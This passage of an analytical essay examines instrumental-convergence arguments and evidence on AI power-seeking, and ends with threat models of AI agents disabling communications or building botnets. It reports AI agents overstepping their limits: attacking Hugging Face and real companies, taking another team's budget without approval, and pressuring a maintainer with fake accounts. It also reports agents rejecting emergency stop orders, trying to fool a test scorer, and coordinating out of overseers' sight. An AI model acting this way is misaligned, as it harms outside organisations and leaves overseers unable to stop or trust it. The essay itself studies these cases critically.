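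I think Dreamland shows that such a fraction shouldn't be read as the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown, because the fraction depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possible futures. It is a weaker objection to the simpler point that an AI with a goal in the outside world, such as mining copper, makes no progress on it while dreaming.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents don't get their values by shuffling. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers the robbery, so half of the shuffles favour crime. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share to three-quarters. But the longer list of possible crimes doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they say that some shuffles may be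 more likely than others in practice. How likely each one is depends on training, which their model leaves out.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet proved a satisfactory general claim about power, and tries to find out how much of such a claim is true.

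In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a branching tree of decisions and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. From each position in the tree, it can bring about a range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. A position gives the agent more power if this range is wider.

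To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the scores of any two outcomes leaves a utility function exactly as likely as before. It must be regular, so that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions. And it must give no probability to an agent that scores all outcomes equally, since such an agent has no goals to speak of. Tarsney then compares pairs of positions in four ways:

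| Kind of power | When a position gives more power than its rival | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the rival does, and some others | Chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | It extends the rival's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the test for inclusion once the outcomes are relabelled | Chooses it at least half the time |
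| Permuted interiority | It meets the test for interiority once the outcomes are relabelled | Chooses it more often than not |

The shutdown case illustrates inclusion if an AI that stays on can still switch itself off later. Outcome A then remains available, so the AI loses nothing by staying on. With probability 2/3, B or C is best and the AI stays on. With probability 1/3, A is best and the AI has no preference between switching off now and later. If it then chooses by coin toss, its overall probability of staying on is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Tarsney argues that survival usually resembles this case, because a surviving agent can get nearly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

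Information has a similar advantage, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always act as if it hadn't learned it. Resources such as money and computing power can give an agent more options of every kind, though Tarsney admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and in those cases the four comparisons often can't rank the resulting positions. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two positions, a veto and a boost. When there are three outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one, which leaves each of the other two with a 1/2 chance. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a 3/5 chance, which leaves the others at 1/5 each.

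| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, two score 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. A symmetric and regular distribution can consist almost entirely of either type. So predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

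The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then get the maximum score of 1. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as an agent's control improves.

Even so, the agent has to weigh the chance of gaining power against what it already has. Suppose a failed attempt to gain absolute power would leave either agent with 0. The hard-to-please agent, which can expect 3/5 from the boost, should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. The easy-to-please agent already gets a full score from the veto, so it has no reason to try. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals, where power is difficult to seek and no one can hope for near-complete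 control. It predicts most for an AI with a good chance of taking control of everything.

None of this automatically makes the agent a threat to others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking anything from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. The use of land and energy is closer to that case, since a field under solar panels generally can't grow a full crop of wheat.

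### Gallow's even odds

Gallow is more sceptical. Gallow also assumes a rational AI with randomly drawn desires, and requires that the AI be no more likely to value one possible world than another, that its desires vary symmetrically around a common average, and that how much it values one world be independent of how much it values any other. Under these assumptions, for any two actions in a single decision, the AI is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is destroying humanity and the other is dancing.

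This is compatible with the two-thirds result. In the shutdown case, the AI has three complete plans: shut down, stay on and pick B, or stay on and pick C. In any pair of these plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. But two of the three begin with staying on, so the AI's first move is to stay on two times in three.

The same point came up in the comments on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. A reader argued that most random agents would gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that there are more such plans, which favours seeking power early, but that they also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader then objected that the comparison should be between all the plans that include improving technology and all those that don't, so even odds between any two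 single plans don't settle the matter.

The finished paper identifies three biases in a random agent. The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble over many outcomes averages good and bad ones and is seldom the best option. It tends to keep its present desires, at least in many simple decisions. It also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose an AI sees ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It waits on the first day nine times in ten, because the first prize is its favorite only one time in ten. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the second bias and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

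Gallow accepts the mechanism behind the theorem of Turner and colleagues but disagrees about what follows from it. Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. For example, an AI might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it lives. A random agent will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Killing humanity might also reduce the number of choices an AI faces, since other thinking agents keep creating new ones. And an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they very rarely choose either.

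Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, as is anything else you can have on those terms. Tarsney replies that simple results can still have consequences. If a position extends what an agent can do in every direction, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it, whatever its goals. This answers the triviality objection, but it doesn't establish how large a risk the agent would accept or how often real choices are so clear-cut. Tarsney concedes that they rarely are.

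On balance, Gallow's even odds do little to weaken the claim that AI systems would tend to keep their options open, but Gallow is right that this tendency falls far short of making catastrophe the default result. Still, Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Random goals or restraining values

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and Tarsney says explicitly that the paper gives no reason to think real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. The random agent represents ignorance about a system's goals, so its usefulness depends on how little developers know about those goals after training the system.

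*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods can produce a huge variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. An AI can end up with an unwanted goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. An AI may also learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys became plentiful. An AI with unwanted goals might also have reason to hide them.

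Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from what people want, but it wouldn't kill anyone. For a catastrophe to happen, the AI would have to either give far too little weight to the disempowerment of people or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs their loss. The earlier worked example shows the second kind of error, since a larger yield from the human region outweighed the agent's concern for the people in it.

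Thorstad thinks language models make such errors less likely, because they understand moral reasons and don't need their goals written as a simple formula. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its only aim. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

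This is good evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system could understand a moral reason perfectly and give it no weight. A model may also act differently when it has a task and tools than its writing in a conversation would suggest, and the incidents of 2026 made this possibility harder to ignore. The old tomato and key-collecting agents are weak evidence in the other direction, since they were simple systems with nothing like a language model's knowledge of what people care about.

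A trained AI might be a bundle of habits, each useful in some training situations and competing to control its behaviour, rather than any kind of maximiser. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that highly capable systems will be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems. A system that plans can recognise that power is useful even if it has no single overriding goal. Habits could also be dangerous if training had rewarded the ones that gain power. They concede that such systems may be less drawn to extremes than a consistent maximiser.

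Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also concede that the argument depends on the kind of goal an AI has. Owning a continent would hardly help an AI whose goal is to "have fun tonight", because that goal is limited in time and place. "Maximise pleasure" has no such limit, so more resources always help. They expect strong commercial incentives to push developers towards AI systems with open-ended goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that even an open-ended goal is enough. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe it, Sharadin's argument is that an extreme amount of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount. They answer that for an AI far more capable than people, disempowering humanity would have great benefits and very few drawbacks.

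I find Gallow's objection to that last step the most useful in the debate. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the cost of displacing people is low has already assumed something about what the AI wants. If an AI cared about people's lives, displacing them would be costly to it, however easy it was.

The disagreement is therefore about whether training leaves an AI with values that restrain it, and whether they would still restrain it when it has much more to gain. People who compare the AI to a random maximiser expect few such values, while Thorstad expects it to be more like an ordinary person who wants money but won't rob a bank. Gallow disagrees with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung about how worrying instrumental convergence is, but all three say that settling the matter will take evidence about real AI systems.

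## Do today's AI systems seek resources or disregard harm to others?

By December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about how real AI systems behave. Researchers had run language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as agents in controlled tests, and agents from leading developers had broken into outside organisations' computers during security exercises that went wrong.

In each case, it matters whether the AI took resources nobody had given it, whether it did so for its assigned task or an aim of its own, and whether it gave any weight to outsiders who could be harmed.

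### Competing for energy in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that forage for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 by reaching an energy source, and dies when it runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The agents' instructions listed these rules but set no goal, not even survival.

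In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of its trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers think GPT-4o's drop hints that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The evidence for this is weak. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model and version. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six, and a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in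 twelve. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the larger ones, never attacked.

Some of these agents clearly took resources at a neighbour's expense. But instrumental convergence is about seeking resources as a means to other goals, and these agents had no task for the energy to serve. Their neighbours were also AI agents, and the rules of their world listed killing as an option. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival reasoning from human writing, which would make the attacks closer to imitation than to strategy.

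In a separate test, the agents did have a task, which was to fetch treasure. When the route crossed poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%. An agent pursuing only its task might also hesitate, because it could die before reaching the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation.

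### What models write as training proceeds

If training a model to achieve goals produces instrumental drives, one might expect those drives to grow as that training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested for this growth in 16 versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. They gave each version the 76 written scenarios in InstrumentalEval, a 2025 collection on topics such as evading shutdown, running extra copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI model judges whether each answer contains that kind of reasoning.

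| Point in training | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning here means rewarding the model for correct answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The share of flagged answers nearly doubled, then fell to less than half its starting level. For a larger model from the same family, the share started at 36% and ended at 22%.

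The peak is the least certain figure because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They agreed on 88% at the end of training.

The result is evidence against a simple rule that more goal-directed training means more power-seeking, but it doesn't show much beyond that. Writing a good argument for avoiding shutdown is not the same as avoiding it, and Alparslan and colleagues note that rewards for solving maths problems may create little pressure to gain power. Training an AI to run a business for a year might have a different effect.

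### Maintenance work and office budgets

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how seven models acted when given control of a computer and ten maintenance jobs in a row, such as creating an account with limited rights. It counted taking more access or resources than a job required as power-seeking. Each model repeated the ten jobs ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. An AI judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers upheld 40, or 1.4% of the total. After this review, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%.

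Acquiring resources was the second most common of the five kinds of power-seeking that the judge scored, but its average score was only 0.9%, compared with 2.4% for unauthorised changes to the system. The model with the highest overall rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often seems to have been confused. It kept starting jobs that it could see on the list but hadn't yet been assigned, and guessed what they involved. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many jobs didn't raise the average rate of power-seeking.

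The rate was higher for longer jobs, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1% for those that took five or fewer. Some models also refused to stop. When the experimenters sent an emergency stop order with the agreed code, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 rejected it in about 40% of runs. Both treated the order as possibly fake. Attackers do try to trick AI agents with fake orders, so this suspicion has some basis, but an operator who urgently needed to stop the system could not rely on it to obey.

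The evidence for these low rates has some weaknesses. Reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 jobs the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless too. No job could last more than 25 turns. The test does catch blatant cases, though. When Azarm and colleagues told a model outright to expand its access, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on why models take resources. (Dung also co-wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, which defends instrumental convergence.) In one of its seven tasks, an agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can cut costs and ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without the approval company rules require. In another task, the agent can get computing time sooner by using an account that isn't assigned to it.

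They ran ten models three times through eight versions of each task, 1,680 runs in all, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Since the versions differ by one factor at a time, the comparisons say something about causes:

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
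|---|---|
| Block the honest route | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

Models took the shortcut more often when it helped with the task, and most often when nothing else would work. We would expect this pattern if models sought money or computing time as a means of completing the task, but not if they had a general desire for these resources, which should persist even when the money is useless for the task. A closer audit found support for a link between the shortcut and the task in 83 cases, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first.

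The models differed in how they treated the other team. When the honest route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it, and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

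Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users, and no real team lost its budget. They also caution that taking a shortcut in one task doesn't establish that agents with very different goals would all do the same, as the convergence thesis requires.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 harmed real organisations. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the required way, so many agents found that route blocked, the condition that had led to the most shortcuts in the laboratory. Hundreds of agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, the online library of AI models.

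Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did between July 7 and 13. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they took no payment.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent, unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

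The agents cooperated rather well. They divided the work into separate areas, took orders from coordinators, and developed rules for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan. Some passed their notes to others before their computing budgets ran out. At times they coordinated badly, overwriting each other's work or allowing only 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs and make them fail their tasks, because the results might help the other agents. One asked for a delay but gave in when another agent pressured it to keep its promise. These agents gave up self-preservation fairly readily, though some had reasoned that they had already lost their chance of passing.

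The agents took resources, mostly to cheat on the test. They used stolen credentials, copied private data, gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's systems. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were trying to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed OpenAI was using to read their records and check that they had solved the task in the intended way.

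That sample also contains the best evidence of broader interests. Of the 100, 66 showed interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials in general, and 21 in helping other agents. Some agents wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the group, without saying what for.

The agents gave little weight to Hugging Face's interests. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but only a few held back. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use the stolen access, and a third vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher because it considered this manipulation. A far more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

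No agent warned a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything and didn't look for one.

The finer details of the investigation may be unreliable. The investigators had six days on site and more text than anyone could read, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and suspect that it described the attackers too charitably. They didn't have time to check the counts of motives closely. They also couldn't question the main model, and the agreed scope didn't cover how its training had produced the behaviour.

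### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own model, Claude. All four happened in security exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
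|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that everything was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
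| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Hardly considered the possibility |

For the last of these, SecurityWeek reported that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in 1%. The model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task after finding its target unreachable.

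Mythos 5 came closest to seeking resources in the everyday sense. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but only because it needed to buy a phone number for its next step. When that failed, it found a free alternative and continued the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

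In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulated ones. It changed its view after replaying parts of the records with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it might be doing harm, but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

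Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that the lack of permission restrained it more than concern for the victim did, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

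### Telling the model that its target is a real person

Mythos 5 also went beyond its exercise during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

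UK AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in a simulation. In some replays, they told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but it attacked no less often (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

The model may have given the maintainer no weight. Or it may not have believed what the researchers told it, and in a replay it would have been right not to. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its arguments for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

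This is the best evidence so far of the kind of indifference that the theory describes. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous proof that the systems were real, its indifference wasn't complete. But it may have stopped because real systems were against the rules of the exercise, in which case it still gave no weight to the people who owned them.

The newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. They may therefore have attacked less partly because they thought they were being tested.

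### Lax security or early signs of indifference?

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks in the UK AISI tests "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had given the agents open internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. On this reading, the agents broke into computers because people had trained them and told them to do so. UK AISI accepted in August that its test design was partly responsible, and added that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

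Training may also explain the cooperation. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, so an agent that obeyed a stranger's message may have been doing roughly what it had learned to do.

By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

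Both readings can be largely right, because they explain different things. Poor security explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why so many of them carried on after recognising that they shouldn't, or why GPT-5.5 reported its budget shortfall while GLM-5.1 took the money under identical conditions. It also isn't very reassuring that the agents were doing what training had taught them, because the danger Omohundro and Bostrom described doesn't require a machine to act against its training.

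Willison's reading limits how far the incidents generalise. An agent in a hacking exercise is told to attack something, while the agents doing ordinary office work took forbidden shortcuts in only about one run in twenty. Anthropic also expects such behaviour to be unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

Good benchmark results don't guarantee good behavior either. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, yet an early version had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's checks before release also didn't show how serious the problem in Mythos 5 was.

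### Evidence for a lasting drive

AI systems have now been observed pursuing tasks recklessly. That alone would not displace people, who would lose their land or energy only if AI systems kept acquiring such resources and held on to them. Thorstad distinguishes catastrophic goal pursuit from the ordinary kind, and nothing in these cases comes near the catastrophic kind.

The agents had no aims of their own, but that should not reassure us, because an AI that drained a town's river to cool a copper mine would also be doing its assigned job. The important difference is that a security exercise ends within days, while a mine may run for decades and can always produce more copper. An agent whose task is about to end has no use for a stock of money or computing power afterwards, so we can learn little from these incidents about what it would do with a task that never ended.

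The Hugging Face agents came closest to accumulating resources. Their shared tools, credentials and notes outlasted the individual agents that collected them, and new agents used them within minutes or hours. But the project lasted only a few days. Activity fell sharply after most of the coordinating agents stopped running, and it was already low when Hugging Face shut out the rest.

A direct test would have to run for much longer. Azarm and colleagues propose tasks that last days or weeks, in which control over a system could build up. In such a test, researchers could give agents with unrelated goals more money and computing time than their work needed, then check whether the agents returned the surplus when they finished. If most of them kept it or sought more, that would be evidence of a lasting drive to accumulate.

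## Could AI agents disable the world's communication networks?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into one company's servers. Disabling communications around the world would be a much larger task, and nobody has tried it. The best evidence on whether it is possible comes from how the networks are connected and from accidents that have shut down large parts of them.

### What a message depends on

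Suppose someone in Lisbon checks a bank balance on a phone. The phone sends a radio signal to a nearby mast, which needs electricity and a precise time signal to stay synchronised with the masts around it. The phone looks up the bank's numerical address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Routers, the machines that pass data from one network to the next, then find a path to that address. If the bank's computers are on another continent, the data will almost certainly cross the ocean through a cable on the seabed. The bank may rent its computers, as many firms do, from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those computers probably run an operating system and a security program that thousands of other organisations use. Most phone calls now also travel as data, so they rely on much of the same equipment.

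A fault anywhere along this chain can stop the message, but most faults stay local. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners, equipment and staff. When one fails, routers can usually send data around it, and customers of a rival phone company may not notice. No central control room runs the whole system, so anyone who wanted to shut it all down would have to disable very different networks one after another and keep each one down while its engineers tried to restore it.

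Shared suppliers take away much of this protection. Suppose that each of three hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three lose them in the same month is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If the hospitals all use the same security program, and that program is the only thing that ever brings their computers down, the chance is one in a hundred. This is the common-mode failure that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Each hospital is as reliable as before, but the other two no longer provide a backup.

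### Two accidental failures

The largest example so far involved security software. Organisations install CrowdStrike's software to detect intruders, and the company regularly updates it to recognise new kinds of attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike released a faulty update on July 18, 2024. The update called for 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, and when the program tried to read the missing one, the whole computer crashed (The Hacker News, 2024).

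Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Yet it grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and left people unable to reach banks or health services, as Malay Mail (2024) reported. Microsoft said this was because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. The percentage of machines that fail is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since a computer at an airline's check-in desk matters to far more people than one at home.

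CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help the machines that had already crashed. The security program starts together with Windows, so most of them crashed again each time someone switched them on, before they could download a correction, and somebody had to go to each one. Microsoft offered a repair tool that technicians could carry on a USB stick. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* (2024) describes fallbacks for machines that couldn't use it, including starting the computer over a local network and, as a last resort, wiping it and reinstalling everything. If each repair took fifteen minutes, which is a plausible figure, 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work.

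Thousands of organisations did this work at the same time with their own staff. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by July 29, eleven days after the update, the number of computers connected to the company's service was about 99% of what it had been before. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete.

On October 20, 2025, part of Amazon's cloud failed. According to Amazon, two automatic processes interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the naming records of a database service in northern Virginia. The database was still running, but other programs could no longer find it. Apps such as Snapchat and Signal stopped working for many users, as did the websites of several British banks. Amazon's engineers corrected the entry by hand within three hours, but because of the backlog, full recovery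 took around fifteen. The CrowdStrike failure lasted days. This one was shorter mainly because the engineers could do all of the repair work remotely.

Neither accident disabled the internet. Cables and routers kept working, and most websites stayed up. But each time, a single mistake at one supplier stopped important services in many countries at once. An AI agent that gained control of such a supplier could cause the same kind of outage deliberately.

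### Amodei's warning

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He wrote that it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A botnet is a large set of hijacked computers under one controller. People have long run botnets without help from AI. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that Mirai, a 2016 botnet, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. It also reports that in March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The devices' owners usually noticed nothing.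 The controllers rented the devices out to other criminals, who used them to flood websites with so much traffic that real visitors couldn't get through.

Amodei gave two reasons for the warning. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, which Amodei attributed mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei accepted that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Together, these reasons led Amodei to predict that agents that behaved just as badly but were much more capable could do catastrophic harm.

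This worry is reasonable, but it is extrapolated from one case. That case gives the weakest support for the word "persistent", because the Hugging Face agents kept going for only a few days, on computers that belonged to OpenAI. The damage figure is also far beyond any precedent. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. That estimate leaves out smaller firms and other countries, but even $200 billion would be nearly forty times as much.

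Other incidents support Amodei better on reach. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board and left about 18,000 posts there. Researchers then found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used the same way. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers use in their own software. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to 字母榜. If the link is real, AI agents have already tampered with a common supplier, although nobody has reported a widespread failure as a result.

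### What "take over" could mean

Many security experts rejected the warning within days. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected their objections along with some replies. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, because its networks and technologies vary so much, and said that the more useful question was what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei's essay doesn't define it. The phrase could cover at least three different outcomes:

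| Meaning | What it would take | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling nearly every connected device | Breaking into very different systems on tens of thousands of networks | None |
| Keeping a huge botnet that defenders can't remove | Millions of hijacked devices, and somewhere for the AI itself to run | Botnets of this size, which people ran and the authorities eventually disrupted |
| Making important services fail in many countries | Control of a few widely used suppliers | The CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident and lasted days |

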